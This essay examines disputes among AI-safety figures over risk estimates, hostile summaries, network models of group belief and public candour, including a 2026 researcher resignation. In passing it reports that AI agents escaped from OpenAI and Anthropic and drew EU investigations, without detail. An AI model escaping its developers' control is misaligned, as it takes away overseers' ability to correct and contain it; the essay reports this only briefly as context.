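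## What it costs to criticise other people's estimates

People who worry about AI often criticise one another. In April 2026, people who nearly all think AI might kill everyone quarrelled, less about the size of the risk than about whether some of them were hiding how worried they were, and whether accusing them of it did harm. Both main opponents later took back part of what they had said, so the quarrel is good evidence of the harm such criticism does and what it can achieve.

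### The dispute of April 2026

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, had said on the social network X that effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have done more good than harm on AI risk. Someone asked what the harm was. He answered that effective altruists had provided early money and staff for two of the leading AI companies. He also accused them of calculating how to present their views instead of simply reporting them, and of invoking modest epistemology whenever it helped them dismiss an unwelcome view. He then attributed three beliefs to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy:

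1. AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist shouldn't speculate about dangers that nobody can observe yet.
2. Unless someone proves that alignment is intractable, we should act as if we had it under control. Unless someone proves that governments can cooperate on AI, we should assume that they can't.
3. Worried people should play down their fears so as not to look like alarmists, and save their influence for later.

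Scott Alexander replied that this wasn't true. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had publicly put his p(doom) at 50% and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had put his at 25% and said he wished the world had five or ten more years before human-level AI. Alexander thought the only thing they hadn't said was that every plan except a pause is hopeless, and that they hadn't said it because they don't believe it.

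He also accused MIRI and some supporters of PauseAI of sabotaging every plan for surviving AI except theirs. He argued that people should try many plans at once because each will probably fail. He added that MIRI had helped start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders and getting Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI. He wanted to support the campaign for a pause, but feared that any help he gave would be used for "knifing other safety advocates" while Altman went on building.

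Buck Shlegeris thought both of them had misdescribed who believes what. Open Philanthropy's AI specialists had spent years thinking about how AI might become misaligned, and they generally put the risk higher than Amodei does. He thought the first belief Bensinger described was a fair, if simplified, account of what Anthropic's leaders think, and that it was somewhat reasonable to accuse the company of the second, but that neither matched the specialists' views. As for the third, the specialists had never pressed him to play down his concerns, and Anthropic's leaders don't see themselves as coordinating with the safety movement at all.

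Shlegeris also told Alexander that MIRI spends very little of its effort attacking other advocates, and that its staff criticise other plans because they think the plans are bad, not to force everyone to adopt MIRI's. He also thought Alexander was wrong to suggest that Amodei finds an AI takeover very plausible.

Both men conceded some points. Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he had meant to, for seeming to criticise everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and for mixing sarcasm into his summaries. He kept his main charge that Anthropic's typical public statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it, doesn't convey how dangerous the situation is. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others. He had seen several of its communications staff do this and had assumed it was policy, until Yudkowsky said it wasn't. He still objected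 to how Bensinger and some people at PauseAI had behaved.

The exchange therefore corrected some factual mistakes about who believes what. It didn't settle whether Anthropic is candid enough, because Alexander pointed to the most alarming things Amodei had said and Bensinger to what Amodei said on average.

### A bad estimate and a possible ally

Shlegeris called Amodei's view of takeover risk "indefensible on the merits", and Alexander basically agreed. But Alexander argued that people who are more worried than Amodei should treat him as something between a friend, an ally of convenience and a negotiating partner. Amodei understands that even a small chance of extinction is very bad, and he has been willing to cooperate to some extent with people who think the chance is large. He might join them fully if events prove them right, unless they have already alienated him and perhaps made him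 a real enemy.

So two people can reject an estimate almost equally firmly and still have to decide separately how to treat the person who holds it. The combinations in this dispute, and in Max Harms's exchange with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, vary widely:

| Critic | Person criticised | View of the position | View of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Amodei | Indefensible | Reasonably honest about his beliefs |
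| Alexander | Amodei | Largely agrees with Shlegeris | A possible ally |
| Bensinger | Amodei | Wrong, and misleadingly presented | Runs a company that behaves irresponsibly |
| Harms | Bentham's Bulldog | Overconfident | Smart and arguing in good faith |
| Shlegeris | Bensinger | Too pessimistic, though he favours much of what MIRI campaigns for | Unreasonable, and should stop working on AI safety |

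Shlegeris shares more of Bensinger's aims than Amodei's, but he was much harsher about Bensinger because he was judging conduct. He thought Amodei had honestly reported a bad estimate, while Bensinger had carelessly told the public what other people think.

Alexander wants critics to be courteous so that Amodei, who runs one of the most important AI companies, stays friendly. But Amodei's position also makes his mistakes matter more than almost anyone else's. If critics are gentlest with the most powerful people, the errors that most need correcting will get the least criticism. Bensinger made a related complaint, that nobody accused Amodei of failing to cooperate when his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* criticised views like MIRI's and called people who hold them "quasi-religious". It was reasonable to object to Bensinger's claims about Anthropic if they were false, but it is hard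 to see why making them was a betrayal if they were true.

Nate Soares pointed out that being frank doesn't require being rude. His example, in a message that Bensinger made public, was telling a senator what you believe and why, adding that the senator needn't agree, and offering to work together where your interests overlap. Someone could tell Amodei in the same way that 5% is far too low. But he would hardly welcome being told that his company should stop doing what it does, however politely someone said it.

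### Summaries that the other side would reject

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested testing a machine by whether people could tell its written answers from a human's. In Caplan's version, a socialist might answer questions as if she were a libertarian, and pass if judges can't tell her answers from a real libertarian's. People now use the phrase more loosely for stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold it accept the statement as their own.

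Bensinger's summaries of the three beliefs would fail this test, as he intended. He wrote his objections into them, hoping to shock people at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy into seeing what he thought was wrong with their position. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the method, saying that a summary of someone's view often shouldn't pass the test, though its writer should ideally warn readers that it won't.

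He has a point. Suppose the managers of a factory say that safety comes first, but have never delayed a delivery to repair a machine. "They put deliveries before safety" may accurately describe how they run the factory, even though they would all reject it. The test measures how well a critic understands what people would say about themselves, and people can be wrong about themselves.

Shlegeris's objection shows what can go wrong. Habryka had said that Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, once said things resembling the first and third beliefs. Shlegeris remembered nothing like that, so he had ChatGPT search her writing. The closest match it found was a request not to share a draft report widely because it was unfinished. Habryka then had ChatGPT reword the beliefs neutrally before searching, and this time it reported a partial match for the first and a strong one for the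 third.

But the rewording had changed the third belief a great deal, to the view that people should choose their messages carefully to stay credible and attract allies. Almost any charity's press officer would agree with that, but few would tell worried people to hide how worried they are. Shlegeris replied that the examples didn't support the original claim as an ordinary reader would understand it. Habryka agreed that the search had found no clear quotations. He was only about 75% confident that any existed in writing, and didn't want to spend hours looking unless it mattered.

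A hostile summary is therefore hard to check. Readers take it as a report of what someone believes, but when a critic asks for evidence, the person defending the summary can fall back on a milder claim that is easier to support. Bensinger could have avoided this by stating what Anthropic's leaders say in one sentence and what he thinks it implies in another. The leaders could then have confirmed or corrected his account of their views, and everyone could have argued about the implications.

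### How Bensinger misread MacAskill

Bensinger had made a similar mistake seven months earlier, without intending any sarcasm. In September 2025 Will MacAskill posted a short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X, where it got over 100,000 views. The book's arguments disappointed him, and he thought its proposed ban was very unlikely to happen and could backfire. He also wrote that the risk of an AI takeover was "enormously important".

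Bensinger answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He said, with some caveats, that MacAskill was more or less asking governments to "sit back and let it happen". MacAskill replied that this was wrong on almost every point:

| What Bensinger took MacAskill to think | What MacAskill said he thinks |
|---|---|
| Governments should let companies race to build superintelligence | We should try everything that helps, including ways to slow the most dangerous period |
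| AI that does AI research won't speed up progress too much | It will speed up progress massively, and this is the main challenge |
| Governments shouldn't monitor computing power | It is good for society to have more options, including this one |
| People who build superintelligence will use it wisely | We will probably ruin the future even if alignment goes well |

MacAskill put the risk at 1–10%, depending on the exact definition. Bensinger had imagined something much lower. He explained to Shlegeris that "enormously important" might have been a polite way of saying the chance was one in 10,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than MacAskill's range. Bensinger had also relied on an old impression that MacAskill wasn't very concerned about near-term disasters.

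MacAskill agreed that he had badly worded his sentence about regulating computing power, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his review didn't sound alarmed enough. Bensinger said he would have felt far better about the review if it had included one more sentence, saying that the option of slowing AI down will be extremely valuable. MacAskill replied that he was very happy to say so, and repeated the sentence word for word.

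They still disagreed about the book's main claim, and Shlegeris thought it was fair of MacAskill to focus on it. But they had argued publicly about several policies they mostly agreed on. Bensinger concluded that he should have asked MacAskill which of two positions he held and explained the problems with each, instead of guessing. Shlegeris suggested showing a summary to an AI model first. He tried this with Bensinger's summary, and the model, using only the review, also rated the summary unfair.

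Habryka had noticed another warning sign. Taken literally, one of MacAskill's sentences meant that he opposed any law against AI companies charging ahead as they have been doing. Habryka thought this implied such a strange worldview that MacAskill almost certainly hadn't meant it. When a careful person seems to have said something absurd, a misunderstanding is often more likely.

People misread MIRI too. Zach Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to call doom inevitable, although their book repeatedly says humanity can survive by not building superintelligence. One commenter suggested he meant inevitable if someone builds it, which would be a fair description of the book. Bensinger complained that people were eager to correct his errors about MacAskill but showed little interest in correcting errors about MIRI.

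### Who pays

A careless critic loses credibility first. After the April dispute, Shlegeris advised readers to place very little trust in what Bensinger says about other people's beliefs. That advice may be fair, but it also makes Bensinger's better arguments easier to ignore. For example, he quoted Amodei as telling lawmakers that the long-term risks were "abstract and distant", and objected that this makes no sense from someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a few years. Readers can check that criticism without trusting Bensinger's opinion of anyone's motives.

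Criticism also takes up the time of the people criticised and lowers their morale. MacAskill had to write a long list of things he didn't believe. Habryka found Alexander's reply to Bensinger so unfair that he seriously considered quitting his work that day. He accused Alexander of "gaslighting", a word that originally meant deliberately making someone doubt their own sanity. Other commenters thought Alexander was honest but had lost his temper, in which case Habryka had mistaken an error for malice.

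Criticism can also damage joint work. Alexander said that the dispute made him less willing to support the campaign for a pause. One commenter compared the situation to the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a percentage of a pie without consulting each other. If the claims add up to 100 or less, both get what they claimed, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any pair of claims that adds up to 100 is stable, whether the split is 50 and 50 or 35 and 65, because a player who claimed more would leave both with nothing and one who claimed less would get less.

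The game doesn't determine which division is fair. The commenter thought the safety movement has the same problem, because nobody has agreed how much respect and support each group deserves, so each group thinks it is cooperating and the other is being greedy. In this interpretation, Alexander's reluctance to support a pause and Habryka's talk of quitting were both threats to destroy some of the pie. Habryka replied that there was a little truth in this, but that he was mostly just exhausted.

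The game explains well why both sides felt wronged, but not what they were arguing about. Whether Open Philanthropy's specialists privately expect catastrophe is a question of fact, so the two sides can't settle it by compromising.

It is also unclear how much joint work suffers. A commenter from PauseAI's British branch said that the branch spends essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates. The commenter added that someone who knew PauseAI mainly through one particular account on X might wrongly think that it mostly attacks more moderate advocates. The commenter also found Bensinger's post opinionated but civil.

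The quarrel also took time that its participants could have spent talking to people outside the movement. Another commenter, who briefs European officials on AI, estimated that about 2% of the policymakers he meets know enough about extinction risk to have an opinion, about 10% have mostly heard dismissals of it, and the remaining 88% have never discussed it. These are one man's impressions, but if they are roughly right, few of the people who will write AI laws would have understood what the April dispute was about.

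### Pressure to keep quiet

Criticising other people's estimates may do the most harm by making the truth harder to find, because people who expect to be attacked for their estimates can keep them to themselves. Both worried people and sceptics say they face pressure to stay quiet.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the sceptical blogger titotal described "massive social pressure". Another participant replied that people at either end of a range usually feel that others are maligning them. If most people in a group want a minimum wage of $15 an hour, members who want $0 and members who want $40 will both feel pushed towards the middle, and reducing that pressure takes active effort. A third participant, who leans towards scepticism, said that people had mostly ignored his arguments rather than attacked them. His experience is imperfect evidence of how sceptics are treated, since someone else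 in the discussion thought his actual estimate was close to the group's median. But Vasco Grilo was willing to argue there, under his own name, that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years is one in a million, about the same as his chance of being killed by lightning in that time.

Worried people face pressure from the label "doomer", which lumps someone who puts the risk at 12% together with someone who puts it at 99%. Alexander thought that many people have a stereotype of doomers, based partly on the real behaviour of MIRI and PauseAI, and that this gives Amodei an understandable reason to distance himself from doomers. If so, the label distorts what moderately worried people say in public, even if it doesn't change their beliefs. Shlegeris doubted that the stereotype explains much in Amodei's case, because most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI and would find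 catastrophe implausible anyway.

Habryka described more direct pressure. He believes that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, stopped funding people who spoke too openly, and that organisers did not invite such people to important meetings for similar reasons. Shlegeris disagreed with him about the funder, though he thought it had been wrong to stop funding Habryka's own organisation. Pressure can also come from the most worried people. One participant in the April dispute said that he constantly meets people who attack him and push him towards strategies that would ruin his ability to get anything done. He had seen hardly any of the behaviour Bensinger complained about, but still expected that it existed.

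None of this testimony shows how common the pressure is. People who have stopped talking about their estimates don't join public arguments about whether anyone has silenced them, so these discussions could easily make the problem look smaller than it is. But someone who has lost an argument or a grant has a motive to call the loss censorship. It would be more informative to ask researchers for their estimates twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names, and compare the answers.

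### How a group can settle too early, or split

Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to study what happens when researchers influence one another too much or trust one another too little. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two treatments without knowing which works better. Each scientist gives patients the treatment that currently seems better, then uses Bayes' rule to update on how many recover and on the results of some colleagues. The important assumption is that nobody keeps testing a treatment they think is inferior.

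If scientists all see each other's results, bad luck in early trials of the better treatment can lead them all to drop it. Nobody then produces the evidence that would change their minds. Zollman found that groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others took longer to agree, but were more likely to agree on the better treatment.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a laboratory that tests a good treatment has a 20% chance of getting misleadingly bad early results and giving up. If two other laboratories copy the first one's decision, there is a 20% chance that all three abandon the treatment. If each decides from its own results, the chance is

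0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Something similar seems to have happened with stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and eventually won a Nobel Prize.

Zollman also found that stubbornness can help a group in the same way as limited communication. A well-connected group does well if its members start with strong opinions, because some of them keep testing a treatment after the others have given it up. But when members are stubborn and also hear from few colleagues, they can keep disagreeing for far too long. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example because the treatments are nearly equally good or each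 scientist collects little data. On easier problems, sharing everything works well.

Zollman's model is a reason not to shame people into giving the same moderate estimate. If everyone who works on AI risk came to believe it was 5%, there might be nobody left to look for evidence that alignment is easy, or that it is nearly impossible. The model applies more to their research than to their estimates, because the scientists in it can count how many patients recover, while nobody can run repeated trials of extinction.

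Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall (2018), in *Scientific Polarization*, added mistrust to this kind of model. Their scientists doubt evidence from colleagues who disagree with them, and the doubt increases with the distance between their credences. Where E is the evidence a colleague reports, d is that distance and m measures how quickly mistrust grows, the listener's credence that the report is correct is

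P(E, after the report) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E, before))

If d is 0, the listener accepts the report completely. Once d × m reaches 1, she learns nothing from it.

Suppose Ada has a 40% credence in a theory. She would move to 60% if she fully trusted a report that a certain experiment succeeded, and to 10% if she were sure it had failed. Before hearing the report, she thinks that success is 60% likely. With m set at 2, her response depends on who tells her:

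| The colleague's credence in the theory | How likely Ada thinks success is after the report | Ada's new credence in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the same as hers | 100% | 60% |
| 60% | 84% | 52% |
| 90% | 60%, as before | 40%, unchanged |

In the simulations, this kind of mistrust often split a group permanently. Some scientists became nearly certain of the better theory, while others gave it up and ignored the people who were still testing it. This happened even though every scientist wanted the truth and reported results honestly. The faster mistrust grew as scientists' beliefs moved apart, the more of them ended up with the wrong belief.

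The sceptics in the eight-week study seem to have shown a similar pattern, saying it would hardly affect them if leading alignment researchers changed their minds. The simulation doesn't prove that mistrust is the reason. The sceptics may have had good grounds for discounting those researchers, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated scientists can't check whether a colleague is reliable. But the model does suggest how an accusation can do lasting damage. If Bensinger persuades his readers that Open Philanthropy's specialists hide their real views, those readers will learn less from anything the specialists publish, including evidence that the readers' own estimates are wrong. An accurate accusation would have the same effect, but the specialists would deserve the loss of trust.

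### What it costs to say nothing

Uncriticised errors also do damage. Bensinger said that people had raised milder versions of his complaints for years without causing a serious change of course. He also recalled that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, others answered that supporting it was crucial because they didn't trust Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Bensinger now considers Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI a disaster. This is one side's account, and it doesn't show that public criticism would have worked better. But it is a fair reason not to assume that a project should be spared criticism because it looks better than its rivals.

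A rough calculation shows how finely balanced the decision can be. Suppose a critic thinks that a company's head badly underestimates the risk, and is considering a public attack. She gives it a 5% chance of leading to precautions that would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that it ends a cooperation that would have lowered it by 0.3 points:

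expected gain = 0.05 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 4 million lives

expected loss = 0.10 × 0.003 × 8 billion = 2.4 million lives

On these invented figures, she should go ahead. If the chance of ending the cooperation were 20%, the expected loss would be 4.8 million lives and she should not. Nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of two, so neither Alexander's fear of alienating allies nor Bensinger's fear of leaving errors alone is enough to settle in general whether to criticise.

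The critic can improve the balance by changing what she says. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, criticised Amodei's essay for strongly implying that Anthropic has alignment covered. In the passage Bensinger quotes, Greenblatt said he didn't think Anthropic had it covered, and that many of its own safety staff probably didn't either. He asked Amodei to distinguish what governments ought to do from what he thinks is politically possible. This was a serious charge against one of the most powerful people in AI, but Amodei could answer it by explaining his plans, without first proving that he was sincere.

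## Whether to state an estimate in public

Greenblatt could criticise Amodei's views because Amodei had published an essay about them. If a researcher keeps an estimate private, nobody else can correct it and politicians can't take it into account. But a public estimate also reaches people who don't know what it is based on, and it may frighten them, mislead them or make them stop listening.

A candid speaker gives listeners an accurate idea of what she believes. If she expects superintelligence to kill everyone but tells a senator only that AI might help terrorists, she has said nothing false, but she has not been candid, because the senator will have the wrong idea of what worries her.

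### The case for speaking plainly

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges people who fear extinction to say so, especially in politics. His argument, partly set out in the comments, runs roughly as follows:

1. People whose main fear is superintelligence often talk to politicians about something milder, such as AI-designed bioweapons, because they think it will go down better.
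2. Politicians are often willing to hear the real fear. Advocates don't notice because they sound ashamed when they mention it, and because they mistake their own discomfort for the listener's.
3. Talking about the milder fear uses up the meeting and confuses people about what the problem is. It also makes them suspicious, since the speaker doesn't seem to mean what she says.
4. So advocates should name the danger that actually worries them.

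Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also points to early praise for his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports that most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they asked declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities they emailed out of the blue replied. The praise shows that a blunt message can win over serious people, but not that bluntness works better than tact, because nobody sent similar readers a tactful version of the book.

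The evidence from legislation is even harder to interpret. SB 1047 was a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of the drafters thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the bill was already too mild, because a demand for annual reports does little to suggest an imminent threat of extinction. He admits that the veto didn't favour either view if both of them could fit it to what they already believed.

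Buck Shlegeris objected that the dinner shows which fears politicians share, not how advocates should express them. He also thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that political staff had already been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023.

### "Even if the chance is small"

Another commenter warned that listeners might dismiss the claim as an appeal to a tiny probability. People constantly hear that they should worry about something unlikely because it would matter so much if true, and they learn to ignore such arguments. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. Most people would sensibly refuse to give their wallet to a stranger who promised to come back tomorrow with a reward, even one so vast that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seemed worth the money.

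Soares agrees that "even if the chance is very small" is a harmful argument when it comes from someone who thinks the chance is large. He wants that person to say "I'm not talking about a tiny risk." But he went too far when he added that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the risk is really small. One commenter recalled that the researcher Quintin Pope had estimated the risk at around 1%, and another had met educated sceptics whose estimates were no higher than that.

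The objection is harder to answer for someone like Ines, whose all-things-considered estimate is 1.9%, because she can't honestly call AI her most likely cause of death. But 1.9% is about twice an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and people don't generally regard wearing a seat belt as falling for Pascal's mugging. She will probably answer the objection better by comparing the risk with others of that size than by dwelling on how terrible extinction would be.

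### The case for restraint

An extreme estimate can cost its holder the audience. In an online exchange about MIRI's communications, a critic who shares many of MIRI's fears complained that a figure like 99.9% sounds crazy and takes a long argument to defend. People who hear it first may then reject a much simpler point, that nobody should build a smarter species without being fairly sure it won't turn on us. (The critic conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't used such a figure for some time.)

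Hiding the estimate also has a drawback. An advocate who talks only about bioweapons this year will find it harder to say next year that everyone is going to die. Shlegeris suggests reducing the harm of speaking openly by stating the fear plainly without treating it as obvious. Otherwise, listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid. He learned this partly from giving a talk that came across badly.

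Someone who gives a high estimate also doesn't have to demand that AI development simply stop. A commenter who takes what he calls the 25% perspective said he couldn't honestly tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should go but wrong about what would replace it.

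Stating a high estimate may also drive people to despair. Eneasz Brodski, who co-hosts *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, has seen people become seriously depressed after accepting the arguments for doom. He discussed this with Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at 50% by 2040 and runs a debate show to make people more afraid of it. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira asks whether Brodski would snap his fingers if that made 95% of the world's population wake up with a p(doom) of 95%. "Honestly, I might not," Brodski answers. He would do it if people could go on working, raising children and having barbecues with their neighbours, but he isn't sure that they could.

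Shapira compares fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection. He also thinks many early members of a community known for predicting doom were already inclined to despair, so a wider public would cope better. Brodski partly accepts this. His co-host Steven Zuber is less sure, because fear is most useful to people who can do something about it, and most people can't become AI safety researchers.

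The finger snap is a poor test of candour, though. Shapira's estimate is 50%, so by that estimate the snap would leave most of the world far too pessimistic. It would also give people a belief without letting them examine the reasons, whereas they can reject an estimate that someone merely states. Brodski's worry is a good reason to tell frightened people what they can do, and perhaps not to raise the subject with a friend who is already depressed, but it isn't a reason to give a politician a lower number than one believes.

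Mass panic seems less likely than private despair. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that ended in early June. In the survey, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI. That should reassure people who fear panic, but it is bad news for Soares, because voters can think extinction is likely and still not treat AI as a priority.

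### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Three months after that survey, on 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

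Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his estimate of over 10% within a decade. Axios reported that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and set out how Anthropic would continue building AI. Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days and had 169 million by 13 September.

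Some people thought all this was marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. The fear is also much older than the listing. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers about it by 2008. Goedecke finds the idea too silly to believe, but thinks the people who hold it have earned the right to be treated as sincere.

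Coxon had made a claim about AI and a claim about what his colleagues believe. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are strong evidence that some of the best-informed people at Anthropic believe what he said they do, but much weaker evidence that those people are right.

### How people responded

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Cruz's reaction was the most surprising, since Soares had quoted him in 2025 as a typical opponent of regulation. A week later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were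 rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing.

Coxon should not get all the credit for this. The week before he resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams. A poll reported the day after Coxon resigned found that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the bill. The public had also learned over the summer about the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic.

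Several journalists complained that Coxon's warning was too vague to act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted documents, examples of negligence and proposals for laws, and feared that without them Coxon would cause more anxiety than change. The complaint about proposals is fair. But Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried that racing would force companies to cut corners later, so documents and examples of that negligence couldn't exist yet.

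The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubted that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still thought the companies should stop building more powerful versions of agents that work unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few restrictions. So someone who rejects the case for extinction can still treat Hubinger's estimate as a reason to demand action.

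Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere but that the episode was very bad for the field. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. He feared that people who want faster progress would now dismiss every safety concern as the delusion of "doomers", which would leave little room for people like him.

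The polls that followed give his fear some support. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The gap may have opened well before Coxon resigned, so the polls don't show that he caused it. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. Being concerned about a threat is much weaker than thinking extinction likely, so the 73% doesn't mean that worry had nearly tripled since June. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

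In December both companies were still building more capable models, and the European Commission was planning investigations into the escaped agents, not into anyone's p(doom).

### Is a 10% risk a failed safety test?

Axios explains that people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To the public, it sounds as if Boeing's head of safety had told them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

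People who hear it that way may be wrong about where the number came from. An engineer's failure rate usually comes from tests, while Hubinger's estimate is a judgement. The difference affects how easily new evidence should change it. Suppose that one aircraft engine has failed in 100 of 1,000 test flights. Nobody has tested another engine, but its designer sees a one-in-five chance of a flaw that would make it fail on half its flights, and is sure that it is otherwise safe:

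0.2 × 50% = 10%

After ten more flights without a failure, the estimate for the tested engine would still be 9.9%. The estimate for the untested one would fall to about 0.01%, but a single failure would raise it to 50%.

But no sensible passenger would board either plane today. A 10% chance of dying is just as bad when the estimate reflects ignorance as when it is based on a thousand tests, and regulators don't accept ignorance about a plane's safety as a reason to let it carry passengers. So the public is right about what matters most. If anything, uncertainty strengthens the case for testing before take-off. Testing is harder with superintelligence, because if the first failure could kill everyone, developers can only practise on weaker AIs.

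The comparison with Boeing is incomplete, because a passenger loses little by waiting for a safer plane, but if AI is delayed, people it would have cured could die. A dying patient may reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. But the patient gets to choose, and if a surgeon offered the same operation to eight billion healthy people, few would accept it.

Some listeners also thought the estimate was higher than it was. Newport described Anthropic's staff as saying that they likely couldn't avoid accidentally unleashing a weapon of mass destruction. But "over 10%" doesn't mean "likely", and Hubinger could give that estimate and still think humanity will probably survive. If he does think that, saying so would have made the estimate harder to misread without making it less alarming.

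### What 169 million views are evidence of

Coxon wasn't the first to resign with such a warning. Lichtenberg compares his announcement with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which got about 1 million in two days. Coxon reached about 28 times as many people as Leike because of his timing, not because he had that much more evidence. By early 2026 most Americans had turned against new data centres, and the escaped agents had since given them a concrete example of AI out of control.

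In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how such a warning can spread. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Each mention makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely and more people mention it. Some join in because they assume the others know something, and some because they don't want to look ignorant or heartless.

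A small example shows how little the number of believers can mean. Suppose that people decide one after another whether a claim is true. Each has a private clue that points the right way two times out of three, and each can see what everyone before them decided. If the first two people get misleading clues, both decide wrongly. The third sees two decisions against her one clue and sensibly copies them, even if her clue is right, and so does everyone after her. This happens

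1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

of the time. A million people may then agree on a falsehood, and their agreement reflects only two clues.

A cascade can spread a true warning just as well as a false one. If true and false warnings are equally likely to go viral, then by Bayes' rule, the fact that a warning went viral shouldn't change anyone's estimate. So it would be a mistake either to believe Coxon because his warning got 169 million views or to call it hysteria because it spread so fast. Hubinger's reply is evidence because he had knowledge of his own to add, whereas a singer who shared the warning on Instagram probably had none.

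### Whether to mention that other experts disagree

Besides asking for a softer tone, the critic of MIRI's communications argued that MIRI should tell the public how widely expert opinion varies instead of giving only its own view. The critic thought that saying "Experts disagree completely, so we collectively don't know that this is safe" would persuade more people than the verdict of one man and the colleagues he recruited.

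A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, replied that MIRI speaks only for itself and never claimed to represent a consensus. The staff member added that it would be dishonest for MIRI's leaders to say "we're not sure" if they are sure, and that promising to argue only from the consensus might force them to argue against their own beliefs. The critic answered that "we" could mean humanity, which isn't sure, and that reporting the range of opinion is as honest as reporting one's own. The staff member had already said that MIRI's drafts cite experts with lower estimates.

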